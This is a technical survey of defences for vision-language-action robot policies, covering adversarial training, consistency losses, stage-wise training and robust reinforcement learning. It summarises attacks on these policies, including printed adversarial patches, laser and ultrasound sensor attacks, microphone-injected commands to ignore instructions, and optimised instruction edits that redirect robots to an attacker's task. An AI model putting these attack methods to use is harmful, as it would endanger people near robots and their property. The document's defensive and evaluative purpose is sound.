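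Oddly, SN-TRV has higher clean success than the plain mean even though it changes the weights more. The differences are only 2.6 points on Goal and 2.0 on Long, so they may be due to chance.

Other policies lost more of their clean success. Updates from OpenVLA's own Spatial and Object versions raised its success under EDPA from zero to 59.2% on Goal and 27.4% on Long, but its clean success on Goal fell from 79.2% to 74.4%. For π0, SN-TRV raised success under attack by 40.2 points on Goal, to 89.8%, and by 38.6 points on Long, to 71.4%, but clean success on Long fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. Both of π0's source updates started from the same trained policy, which also seems to have been the target. If so, the π0 result shows that hardening a policy on some tasks protects it on others, but not that this protection carries over between separately trained policies.

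SN-TRV saves computation only if the developer has more than two policies to protect. If each encoder takes about six hours to harden, as estimated earlier for OpenVLA, hardening ten policies with EDPA-AF would take about 60 hours. Hardening two and reusing the updates for the other eight would take about 12 hours.

### Trials on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues also tested SN-TRV in their PiPER trials with π0 and printed EDPA patches. They used four tasks with 100 trials per condition, and each target task received updates from two others. SN-TRV raised average success under the patch from 20.3% to 45.8%. This was 2.7 points lower than EDPA-AF on the target task itself, a difference that could be due to chance.

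A single update raised average success only to 27.5%, whereas single updates had provided most of the protection in simulation. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also do not report how often the robot succeeded without a patch after the transfer, which matters because π0's clean success had already fallen in simulation.

### When an update can be reused

The source and target encoders must have the same architecture and initial weights. Two networks that started from different random weights can compute the same features in different places, so changing the same weights in both may help one and harm the other. An update from OpenVLA therefore cannot protect π0. The developer also needs access to the target's weights, which rules out policies available only through a remote service.

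All four LIBERO suites use the same simulated arm, and all the physical trials used the same real arm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an update would still work with a different robot.

A transferred update also protects only against the kinds of attack that the source defence resists. Under AGSD, the attack that diverts the policy's attention, SN-TRV with EDPA-AF updates gave OpenVLA a success rate of 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long. With SARF updates, SN-TRV gave 71.8% and 43.2%, about the same as training SARF directly on those suites.

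## Training the whole policy on perturbed inputs and actions

Some researchers train the language model and the action head as well as the vision encoder, using disturbed images, instructions and actions. Hardening the vision encoder alone does nothing against reworded instructions, and it can't correct for a worn motor or a push on the arm, which change the movement after the policy has chosen it. Several of these problems can also occur at once.

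*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo et al., ICLR 2026) presents RobustVLA, the broadest of these methods. It trains only on recorded demonstrations, so the name "offline RobustVLA" distinguishes it from a reinforcement-learning method also called RobustVLA.

### Seventeen disturbances

Guo and colleagues first measured how undefended policies cope with 17 disturbances on LIBERO:

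- Actions (5): uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant offset, random jumps to an extreme value, and sudden spikes.
- Camera images (6): Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shift.
- Surroundings (3): a force on the robot, irrelevant objects, and changing light.
- Instructions (3): synonyms, rearranged sentences, and distracting or garbled text.

Action noise of 0.05 (2.5% of the permitted range) cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 0.1 cut it to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part of the system. But they compare noise levels as percentages of each input's or output's range, and the same percentage is not equivalent for images and actions. A network can average out noise over thousands of pixels, but nothing filters the noise on seven movement values before the arm executes them.

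Errors that are always in the same direction are worse than random ones. π0 completed 63.5% of attempts with uniform noise of up to 0.04 on each action value, but only 23.0% with a constant offset of 0.03. If the policy made no corrections, the offset would add up to 3.0 over 100 steps, while the random errors would typically add up to about 0.23 because they mostly cancel out.

Guo and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.3 for the Gaussian action noise, which looks like a misprint. π0 still succeeded in 31.4% of attempts at that level, which is hard to reconcile with total failure at 0.1. A value of 0.03 would fit better.

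Averaged over all 17 disturbances, π0 succeeded in 62.6% of attempts and OpenVLA in 34.4%. Part of this gap exists because π0 also does better without disturbances. But π0 also kept more of its undisturbed success rate, about 65% compared with about 45% for OpenVLA.

### The worst action noise

Offline RobustVLA searches for the small change to a demonstrated action that raises π0's flow-matching loss the most. Let A be the demonstrated action, z the random starting noise, o the observation and v the velocity that the network predicts. Adding δ to the action changes both the mixture that the network receives and the velocity it should predict:

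new mixture = τ(A + δ) + (1 − τ)z = old mixture + τδ

new target = (A + δ) − z = old target + δ

The search therefore looks for

max over δ in the budget of ‖v(old mixture + τδ, o) − (A − z) − δ‖²

Suppose first that the predicted velocity stays fixed. The loss is then ‖r − δ‖², where the residual r is the predicted velocity minus the old target. In one dimension, the worst δ has the opposite sign to r and the largest permitted size ε, so the loss grows from r² to (|r| + ε)².

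In the earlier flow-matching example, the demonstrated value is 0.8 and the target velocity is 1.2. A network that predicts 1.4 has a residual of 0.2 and a squared loss of 0.04. With a budget of 0.05, the worst change lowers the demonstrated value to 0.75 and the target to 1.15, which raises the residual to 0.25 and the loss to 0.0625.

In the real network, the prediction also changes, because the mixture has moved by τδ. Guo and colleagues therefore find δ with PGD, using three steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03. This search takes little computation in π0, because the mixture enters only the small action head and the search can reuse the image features. For OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, they perturb the action before binning it and let it move by at most one bin.

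They describe the effect partly as penalising outliers, the actions that the policy fits worst. The formula only partly supports this. With the velocity fixed, the extra loss is 2ε|r| + ε², which grows with the residual, but more slowly than the ordinary loss. The method therefore puts relatively more weight on small errors. At a budget of ε = 0.05, the loss rises by 56% for a residual of 0.2 but by only 10% for a residual of 1.

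The method keeps a weakness of imitation learning. Training perturbs the action, but the next image still comes from the original demonstration, so the policy gets no practice at recovering from an unfamiliar position.

### Disturbed inputs with the same right action

For inputs, offline RobustVLA changes the image or the instruction and keeps the original target:

‖v(mixture, ω(o)) − (A − z)‖²

Here ω is one kind of disturbance, such as blur, and the policy should produce the demonstrated movement with or without it. PGD then searches for the further pixel change that raises this loss most, with a limit of 8 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. It takes three steps of 2, so a pixel that starts unperturbed can change by at most 6. A longer search might find more harmful changes.

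The loss is only valid if the disturbance leaves the right action unchanged. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, give an example where it does not. To protect SmolVLA, a small open VLA policy, from coloured spotlights, they trained it on images with random colour changes, including hue shifts of any size. A real robot had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed. It succeeded in at most 48.8% of attempts under normal light, compared with 78.8% for the undefended policy. A robot that ignored colour would choose the right ball about half the time. When they varied only properties such as brightness and saturation, and not hue, success rose to 95.0%. The colour changes in offline RobustVLA also leave hue unchanged.

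### Choosing which disturbance to train on

Training on every disturbance equally spends time on ones the policy already handles. Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. At update n, they choose the disturbance i with the highest value of

rᵢ + α√(ln n ÷ nᵢ)

The reward rᵢ is the rise in the flow-matching loss that disturbance i causes, rescaled so that rewards from different stages of training are comparable. The second term favours disturbances that have been chosen less often, where nᵢ is the number of times i has been chosen so far, and α, set to 1, controls the term's weight.

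Suppose 100 updates have used blur 50 times, dead pixels 45 times and rotation 5 times, with rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, respectively. The scores are 0.50, 1.12 and 0.96, so the next update uses dead pixels. As the policy learns to cope with dead pixels, their reward falls and rotation is tried again, although it seemed harmless in its first five trials.

In the published pseudocode, the bandit's reward is the negative of the loss, so it would select the mildest disturbance. This is probably a mistake, since the formula and the explanation both call for the most harmful one.

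The full method minimises the equally weighted sum of the ordinary flow-matching loss, the action-noise loss and the input loss. Training π0 took 30,000 updates on batches of 32. These updates changed all the weights in the action head, but only small added matrices in the vision-language model.

### What offline RobustVLA gained

The table gives π0's success rate (%) on LIBERO, averaged over the individual results in each group of disturbances. "Random inputs" is domain randomization over the input disturbances, and the next three columns each show the method with one part removed.

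| Disturbance | π0 | Random inputs | No input loss | No action noise | No bandit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Actions | 44.5 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Images | 62.6 | 69.9 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 75.6 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings | 74.8 | 67.2 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| Instructions | 80.9 | 69.3 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 88.5 |
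| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 76.6 |

The gains given in the abstract, 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA, are over BYOVLA, a defence that edits the camera image while the robot runs. Compared with the undefended policies, offline RobustVLA gained 14.0 points on π0 and 13.2 on OpenVLA, whose average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%.

Dead pixels and Gaussian image noise, two of the 17 disturbances, account for about half of the total gain on both policies. For π0, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels and from 51.4% to 93.8% with Gaussian noise. Blur and lighting changes hardly affected π0 before this training, so there was little to gain from training on them.

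Action errors remain a serious problem. Training nearly doubled success under a constant offset, from 23.0% to 42.3%, but at the noise level where π0 always failed, the defended policy succeeded only 8.7% of the time. When a force was applied to the robot, a perturbation absent from training, the defended policy's success rate was 3.7 points higher than π0's.

Removing the input loss lowers the average score most, by 11.8 points. Removing the bandit lowers it by 7.3 points, mostly on images, and removing the action noise lowers it by 4.9. On instructions, oddly, each reduced version did slightly worse than plain π0, yet the full method did 7.6 points better. Guo and colleagues think that robustness to one kind of disturbance helps with others. Differences between training runs, which they don't estimate, could also explain some of this result.

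The advantage over π0 persisted in a further test that combined one input disturbance with one output disturbance, where success was 14.5 points higher.

Guo and colleagues also tested the method on an FR5 robot arm with four tasks, such as placing bread on a plate. They disturbed the lighting, motor calibration, camera images and spoken instructions over 160 trials per policy. After training on 25 demonstrations per task, every policy succeeded in every trial without disturbances. With disturbances, offline RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

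More demonstrations also made π0 more robust. On the first task, its success under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while offline RobustVLA went from 92.5% to 95.0%. The gap between them shrank from 55 points to 30, which suggests that part of the method's advantage comes from making up for scarce data. The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance in 40 trials each.

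### An average over preset disturbances

Guo and colleagues define robustness as average success over a set of disturbances, which gives little evidence of how a policy would perform against an attacker. They fixed the type and strength of each disturbance in advance rather than searching for ones that make the tested policy fail. Their "adversarial prompts" are also ordinary distractions, such as an added remark doubting the robot's ability.

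π0's success rate hardly changed with blur, irrelevant objects or different lighting, but it fell by 31 points with an EDPA patch. *DRIFT* (2026) similarly contrasts an earlier benchmark's finding that flow-matching policies are notably robust to simple perturbations with a patch optimised against π0 and π0.5. The attacker uses the policy's gradients once to optimise the patch, then attaches it to the gripper, in view of the wrist camera, and reuses it across tasks.

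Offline RobustVLA's training includes a worst-case search over pixels, so it may give some protection against optimised changes. The 17 tests can't confirm this because none measures task success under such a change. They also use many of the same kinds of disturbance as the training.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

An attacker can also disturb the sensors themselves. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, simulated eight known sensor attacks on LIBERO, partly from patterns they had recorded on real devices. Six target the camera:

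- A laser shone into the lens saturates the sensor.
- A projector adds a false image to the scene.
- A flickering laser produces coloured stripes, because the sensor reads the image line by line.
- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection produces purple stripes.
- Stronger corruption of the same connection joins parts of different frames.
- Ultrasound misleads the image stabiliser, which blurs the picture to correct movement that never happened.

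The other two attacks use ultrasound or a laser to inject signals into the microphone. One drowns out the spoken instruction, and the other adds a command to ignore the instruction and stay still. None of the eight attacks requires knowledge of the policy.

As in the LIBERO-Plus tests, losing the instruction made little difference on the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of attempts. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share the same scene, its success rate fell to 10.2%.

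Lu, Chen and colleagues defended each policy by fine-tuning it on data in which 30% of the samples contained a simulated camera attack of random type and strength. They call this adversarial training, but it is domain randomization over known attacks, because it doesn't search for the worst input. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the four LIBERO suites and, for the attacked columns, over all six camera attacks at medium strength.

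| Policy | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 73.7 | 27.7 | 50.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.4 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 84.1 |

OpenVLA gained the most, partly because the perturbations had hurt it most. Its average success under ultrasound blur rose from almost zero to 44.4%, but under frame corruption it reached only 15.6%. The other three policies receive images from a second camera and had kept most of their success without the defence. The paper reports that the defence lowers clean success by about 3% on average, but its own results across all four policies give a drop of 1.4 points.

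The defence results cover only medium-strength attacks of the six kinds used in training. They leave out both microphone attacks and the strong versions, under which laser blinding had cut OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object to 5.6%.

The simulated attacks may also be too mild. On a real Franka arm, undefended π0 moved a block successfully in all ten trials without an attack, in one of ten with a projected image and in none with frame corruption. In simulation, its average success rates under the strong versions of these two attacks were 91% and 76%. The simulated and real results for π0 therefore differ widely, although Lu, Chen and colleagues see strong agreement between simulation and reality. They did not report real-arm trials of the defended policies, so it is unclear how much protection would remain.

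### Learning robustness in stages

Training on a mix of clean and disturbed data may give a policy conflicting goals, because it should respond to fine details in clean images but ignore many of them in disturbed ones. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that the two goals pull the weights in different directions and that the policy should learn them one after the other.

The method trains the policy for 50,000 updates on disturbed data, then for 8,000 on clean data. The first stage disturbs instructions first and then images, because the instruction tells the policy what to look for. For each type of input, the disturbances become more frequent and severe over three phases. For instructions, severity is the amount of inserted or altered text relative to the original. For images, it is the covered area, the relative change in pixel values or the size of the shift. The second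 stage uses a learning rate ten times lower, to restore precise control without erasing what the policy has learned.

Xie and colleagues tested 28 disturbances, 12 to instructions and 16 to images, and left some kinds out of training. The next table compares the average success rates (%) of different versions of OpenVLA.

| Training | Instructions, trained kinds | Instructions, new kinds | Images, trained kinds | Images, new kinds |
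|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Everything at once | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| No clean stage | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| No rising difficulty | 62.6 | 51.9 | 46.1 | 64.4 |
| STRONG-VLA | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply including disturbances in training. Mixing all the training data in one stage raised success on trained kinds of instruction change by 18.4 points, and STRONG-VLA added another 2.6. Its advantage over mixed training was 3.1 points for new instruction changes, 0.1 for trained image changes and 1.2 for new image changes. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs. Training in two stages without increasing the difficulty did worse than mixed training in all four categories, so separating the stages is not enough by itself.

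The evidence for a conflict is also weaker than it first seems. Xie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between gradients from clean and disturbed data in the original OpenVLA, and found 0.092 for disturbed instructions and 0.511 for disturbed images. A value near zero means that the two kinds of data produce largely unrelated changes to the model, while opposed changes would give a negative value. Mixed training raised the two figures to 0.495 and 0.659, higher than in the finished STRONG-VLA policy.

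STRONG-VLA ended with a lower loss on clean data than mixed training did, 0.013 against 0.155, as expected after 8,000 final updates on clean data alone. The comparison does not include success rates on undisturbed tasks, which would be a better test of whether the clean stage restores precision.

STRONG-VLA's robustness to image noise depended heavily on how strong the noise was. On OpenVLA, it succeeded in 65.0% of attempts with Gaussian noise at the medium level in Xie and colleagues' main tests. At the higher level that Guo and colleagues use, it succeeded in 1.0%, against 60.9% for offline RobustVLA. With colour changes, STRONG-VLA did better, at 69.3% against 38.1%. The offline RobustVLA figures match those Guo and colleagues had already published, so Xie and colleagues seem to have copied them. Differences in test conditions may therefore explain part of either gap.

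In two tasks on a real AIRBOT arm, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 66 of 100 disturbed trials and undefended OpenVLA-OFT in 31. More than half of the difference came from changed instructions in one task. Without disturbances, STRONG-VLA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and the undefended policy in 18.

### Consistency losses

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RoVLA*, return to a search that depends on the policy. Their method makes a flow-matching policy consistent in three ways. It trains on several wordings of each instruction, which a language model generates. It penalises differences between the velocities predicted at two points on the path from noise to action:

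L_EC = ‖v(τ₁) − v(τ₂)‖²

Finally, it moves the image features and the robot's joint state a small distance in the direction that raises L_EC most, and penalises any resulting change in the predicted velocity. This takes one gradient step instead of a full PGD search. Changing features instead of pixels saves computation because the step doesn't have to pass through the vision encoder, but it does nothing to stop a patch from moving the features much further than the training budget allows.

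The penalty on velocity differences can penalize a correct policy. Suppose half the demonstrations go around an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), and the starting noise is 0.2. At the start of the path, the network's input doesn't indicate which action is correct, so its best velocity prediction is the average action minus the noise, 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Later, the mixture of noise and action is enough to identify the action as +1, and the correct velocity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The penalty for this correct change is 1. This problem should matter less in tasks where the demonstrations are similar.

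Luo and colleagues report that their method outperformed the baselines on LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin 2.0 and a real robot. These tests again use changed scenes and wordings, not attacks optimised against the policy. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies a similar penalty to the velocities predicted from different camera views of the same scene. Policies trained with this penalty succeeded more often than those trained on the same images without it, so the gain did not come only from the extra views.

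## Training against manipulated instructions

Offline RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA train policies on preset kinds of instruction changes, such as synonyms or garbled text. But an attacker, or a user with an unusual way of speaking, can use any words. Before training a policy on such instructions, a developer has to decide what the robot should do when it receives them.

### What the robot should do

Suppose the original instruction is "put the bowl on the plate".

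| Kind of instruction | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Set the bowl down on the plate" | The same movement |
| Tampered instruction | The original with a meaningless string added, or a misspelled word | The movement for the original instruction |
| Harmful request | "Throw the bowl at the person" | Refusal |

Consistency training applies to both reworded and tampered instructions. The developer alters the instruction but keeps the demonstrated action as the target, as in offline RobustVLA's input loss, so the method requires no new recordings.

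The same loss doesn't work for harmful requests. If the policy already carries out a harmful instruction, consistency training trains it to carry out rewordings too. The developer needs a different target, such as staying still, and examples of when to use it. LIBERO's demonstrations all show a robot doing what it was told, so they contain no such examples. The right response can also depend on the image, because "put the bowl on the stove" is harmless only if the stove is off or the bowl can stand the heat. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) accordingly lists jailbreaks, which get a system to bypass its safety rules, as a separate class of attack.

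### Why text is harder to search than pixels

PGD can move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, but words can't be changed in such small steps. A program can compute a gradient for the vector that represents "stove", but the slightly shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. The attacker therefore has to try actual replacements, and the number of variants grows quickly as more words are changed. An instruction of eight words with 20 candidate replacements for each has 160 variants with one word changed and 11,200 with two. Testing each of those 11,200 variants 50 times in simulation would take 560,000 attempts.

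Limiting the size of the change is less useful for text than for images. A small change to an image's pixels doesn't change the correct action, but changing "mug" to "jug" alters one letter and names a different object. If an edit changes the instruction's meaning, a robot that follows the edited instruction has made no mistake, and training it to ignore the edit would make it worse at following instructions.

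### Attacks with added or edited text

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) used a search method developed against chatbots to optimise strings that they added to OpenVLA's instructions. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that these strings could make the robot produce a chosen movement and keep producing it over many steps.

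Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, trained a small language model to edit instructions. The model first learned from example edits produced with GPT-5-mini, and then from the outcomes of simulated attempts with π0.5. They tested it on new LIBERO tasks with six policies, including π0.5. Average success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%:

| Suite | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
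| Spatial | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| Object | 97.8 | 88.9 |
| Goal | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| Long | 82.2 | 66.7 |

Each policy had 15 attempts per suite, so one more success raises its score by 6.7 points. The averages over six policies are more reliable, and the 48.9-point loss on Goal is far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of this loss is a failure of robustness. The attacker changed 13 characters on average, but the limit was 200, enough to replace a short instruction completely. One of its tools swaps an object's attributes, which can change the task. Wu, Shi and colleagues penalise large edits but describe no check that the edited instruction still has the same meaning.

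They also trained attackers with other aims. One made the robot's movements 55% longer on average. Another raised the number of constraint violations, such as collisions and excessive force, by 33%. Nearly all of that rise came from Goal and Long.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues define success more strictly. The edited instruction must still read as the original command and not mention the attacker's task, yet the robot must complete the attacker's task instead of the original one. Their search runs candidate edits in the simulator and favours those that make the policy act as it would if asked directly to do the attacker's task. The edits have to be run because the policy uses the instruction at every step, and its early movements change the images it receives later.

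The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of eligible attempts across the nine policies, and in more than 90% for seven of them. The typical edit changed two to five characters. In π0.5, the effect depended on the word for the destination. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the network's internal values for the misspelled word with those for the correct one, the first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task.

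These rates count only attempts in which the policy could complete both tasks when asked normally. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 69.4% of attempts when asked directly, so its 91.8% attack rate corresponds to at most 64% of all attempts. The attacker could also rehearse in the same scene with the same starting state, which would rarely be possible with a real robot.

### Ordinary rewordings that cause failures

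Red teaming means trying to be the first to find inputs that make a system fail. *Red Teaming Language-Conditioned Robot Models via Vision Language Models* introduced an early version for robots, called Embodied Red Teaming (ERT). A vision-language model writes new instructions based on an image of the scene and some examples. The robot policy tries them in simulation, and the instructions it fails most often become the examples for the next round.

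A search that rewards only failure tends to keep finding the same few tricks. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its instruction generator to produce instructions that are varied as well as harmful. In tests on π0 and OpenVLA, these instructions cut average success from 93.33% to 5.85%. A program chose them because they cause failures, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary users would make the robot fail.

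Ordinary changes in wording can still make a policy fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always turned on a simulated stove when told to "switch on the stove", but did so only 2% of the time when the instruction called it a "hot plate". One likely reason is that policies are trained on few wordings of each task. LIBERO has one instruction per task, and DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings, has at most three per recording.

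### Training on rewordings

A developer can add more wordings without recording more demonstrations:

1. Have a language model write many versions of each instruction, preferably with an image of the scene.
2. Discard those that change the task. In LIBERO, the new instruction must call for the same final condition, such as On(bowl, plate). Comparing sentences for overall similarity is not enough, because "open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer" are nearly identical.
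3. Attach the remaining versions to the existing demonstrations and train the policy to produce the same actions.
4. Test it on rewordings from a different generator, because the policy may have learned only the habits of the first one.

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang et al., 2026) retrained three policies on wordings that had caused failures. Its generator, Q-DIG, looks for one instruction in each of eight styles, such as slang, rare words or needless detail. It scores an instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate with that wording. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and zero when it always fails. This steers the search away from nonsense and instructions for a different task, but also from the worst case, a valid rewording that always causes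 failure.

To keep an instruction's meaning unchanged, Q-DIG relies on this score and on a vision-language model that receives an image of the scene. It has no separate check. Participants in a 40-person study ranked its instructions as more human-like than those from ERT or from plain rephrasing by a language model, but this doesn't establish that the instructions still described the original task.

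Srikanth and colleagues generated ten instructions per task with each of the three methods, then trained on eight of them and kept two for testing. The table gives success rates (%) on LIBERO's Goal suite. GR00T N1.6 is a policy from NVIDIA.

| Policy and training | Original wording | New plain rephrasings | New ERT wordings | New Q-DIG wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no rewordings | 97.4 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
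| with plain rephrasings | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| with ERT | 94.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 76.4 |
| with Q-DIG | 93.8 | 84.7 | 66.9 | 88.9 |
| π0.5, no rewordings | 96.8 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| with plain rephrasings | 96.8 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| with ERT | 96.4 | 95.9 | 69.6 | 74.8 |
| with Q-DIG | 96.4 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| GR00T N1.6, no rewordings | 77.0 | 28.2 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| with plain rephrasings | 51.6 | 44.4 | 36.1 | 42.4 |
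| with ERT | 46.6 | 30.1 | 41.9 | 33.6 |
| with Q-DIG | 64.8 | 47.7 | 37.6 | 55.1 |

The OpenVLA-OFT results show why a policy should also be tested on wordings from a generator not used in training. Training on Q-DIG wordings raised success by 25.0 points on new Q-DIG wordings but by only 0.7 on ERT wordings, and it lowered success on plain rephrasings. Training on ERT wordings transferred better, raising success on Q-DIG wordings by 12.5 points. For GR00T, Q-DIG training raised success by about 20 points on wordings from each of the three generators but lowered it by 12.2 points on the original instructions.

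On π0.5, all three kinds of training gave similar results, so searching for failures had no clear advantage over asking a language model for rephrasings. On OpenVLA-OFT, training on the plain rephrasings seriously hurt performance. Srikanth and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to irrelevant quirks of the text. The training run may also have gone wrong, because plain rephrasings gave the best overall result when the team trained OpenVLA-OFT on five tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. There, plain rephrasings raised success on new wordings from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 54.3% for ERT and 52.2% for Q-DIG.

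Some of the drop in performance on original instructions may come from splitting each task's 50 demonstrations among nine instructions, which left only five or six with the original wording. Pairing every demonstration with all nine wordings would avoid this without new recordings.

OpenVLA-OFT was also tested on a real robot arm with two new wordings of "push the coke can", ten trials each. Retraining it on Q-DIG instructions raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 7 with one wording and from 8 to 9 with the other. Only the first gain is too large to attribute to chance.

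The evidence for retraining on discovered failures is thin. Srikanth and colleagues tested the retrained policies only on instructions they had generated against the original policies. A new search might find other wordings that make the retrained policies fail. One reason to expect this is that a π0 policy Watts and Cui tested, which had trained on rephrased instructions, still gained or lost up to 61 points after a single edit to the instruction.

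There is even less evidence for training against optimised strings. STRONG-VLA's training includes inserted and altered text, but it doesn't search for the most harmful version. Wu, Shi and colleagues attacked policies without retraining any, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested only defences that clean up the instruction before the policy receives it.

### Policies that ignore the instruction

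A policy can also satisfy a consistency loss by ignoring the instruction, because if its output depends only on the image, every rewording produces the same action. Ordinary training may not prevent this. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, each task has its own starting scene, so the image alone identifies the task. Srikanth and colleagues found that policies could solve such tasks without using the instruction, so they used the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from the same scene. This may also be why the edits in *SABER* did much more damage on Goal than on Spatial or Object.

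In the LIBERO-Plus tests, rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average, less than most other changes did. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues' tests with no instruction and with a different target object suggested that this was because the policy ignores the instruction, not because it understands language well. They also thought it unlikely that the policy looks for a few keywords, because replacing the names of objects with descriptions made little difference.

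This explanation does not fit every policy. Rewording the instructions cut the original OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 26.8% and π0's from 94.2% to 61.0%, so their actions depended on the words. It does not fit every suite either. Fei and colleagues report that removing the instruction caused a large loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on Long. This is surprising because on Goal, a policy without an instruction can only guess which of ten tasks to do, so it should succeed about 10% of the time. That is close to the 10.2% measured in the Phantom Menace tests when noise drowned out the instruction.

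Results also conflict for instructions to do a different task. OpenVLA-OFT almost always failed when Fei and colleagues named a different object, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that it completed an average of 94.8% of their alternative tasks across all four suites when asked directly. Puthumanaillam and colleagues may have chosen tasks closer to the policy's training data. A policy that does use the instruction may also fail at a new task because it never learned the movement.

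A fair test therefore needs two tasks in the same scene that the policy can complete when the instructions have their usual wording. The tester then rewords both instructions. Suppose one policy always attempts task A when given the reworded instructions, so it succeeds in 95% of attempts when asked for A and none when asked for B. A second policy succeeds in 80% of attempts when asked for A and 75% when asked for B. Testing only task A would favour the first policy, even though it ignores the instruction. Averaged over both tasks, the success rate is 47.5% for the first policy and 77.5% for the second.

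## Robust reinforcement learning for robot policies

In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task, usually in a simulator, and learns from the outcome. Unlike training on recorded demonstrations, this exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them. Researchers do this after imitation learning, as "post-training", because a policy that started with random movements would almost never complete a task.

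One simple version compares several attempts from the same starting scene. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and its advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely, including a second try after a missed grasp if there was one.

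This works only if the policy sometimes recovers by chance. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. An EDPA patch cuts OpenVLA's success to zero, so training with that patch in view from the start would give no signal. A developer would have to begin with weaker disturbances or add rewards for partial progress.

### Adversaries that act over a whole episode

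Robust reinforcement learning adds an adversary, ν, that tries to lower the total reward of the policy, π:

max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Three formulations share this objective and differ in what the adversary may change.

In a state-adversarial decision process, the adversary changes what the policy observes. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, let the adversary change each number in the observation by at most ε. If the true state is s, the policy receives some s̃ with |s̃ − s| ≤ ε and draws its action from π(a|s̃). The reward still depends on the true state, because changing the observation does not move any physical objects.

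In an action-adversarial process, the adversary changes the robot's action rather than its observation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the policy chooses an action a, but the robot executes a + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε. The paper also describes two older variants, in which the adversary proposes its own action b. In one, the robot executes b with a fixed probability. In the other, it always executes a weighted average of a and b. Suppose a is 0.5, b is −1 and the adversary's probability or weight is 10%. The average is 0.35 at every step, a small error that the policy can learn to correct. In the random variant, the robot executes 0.5 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, and a single −1 could ruin a grasp.

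The third formulation is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. The adversary disturbs the environment, for example by applying a force to the robot, and the next state depends on both the policy's action and the disturbance. Training against changes in the environment can also help with the difference between a simulator and the place where the robot will work, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls the reality gap.

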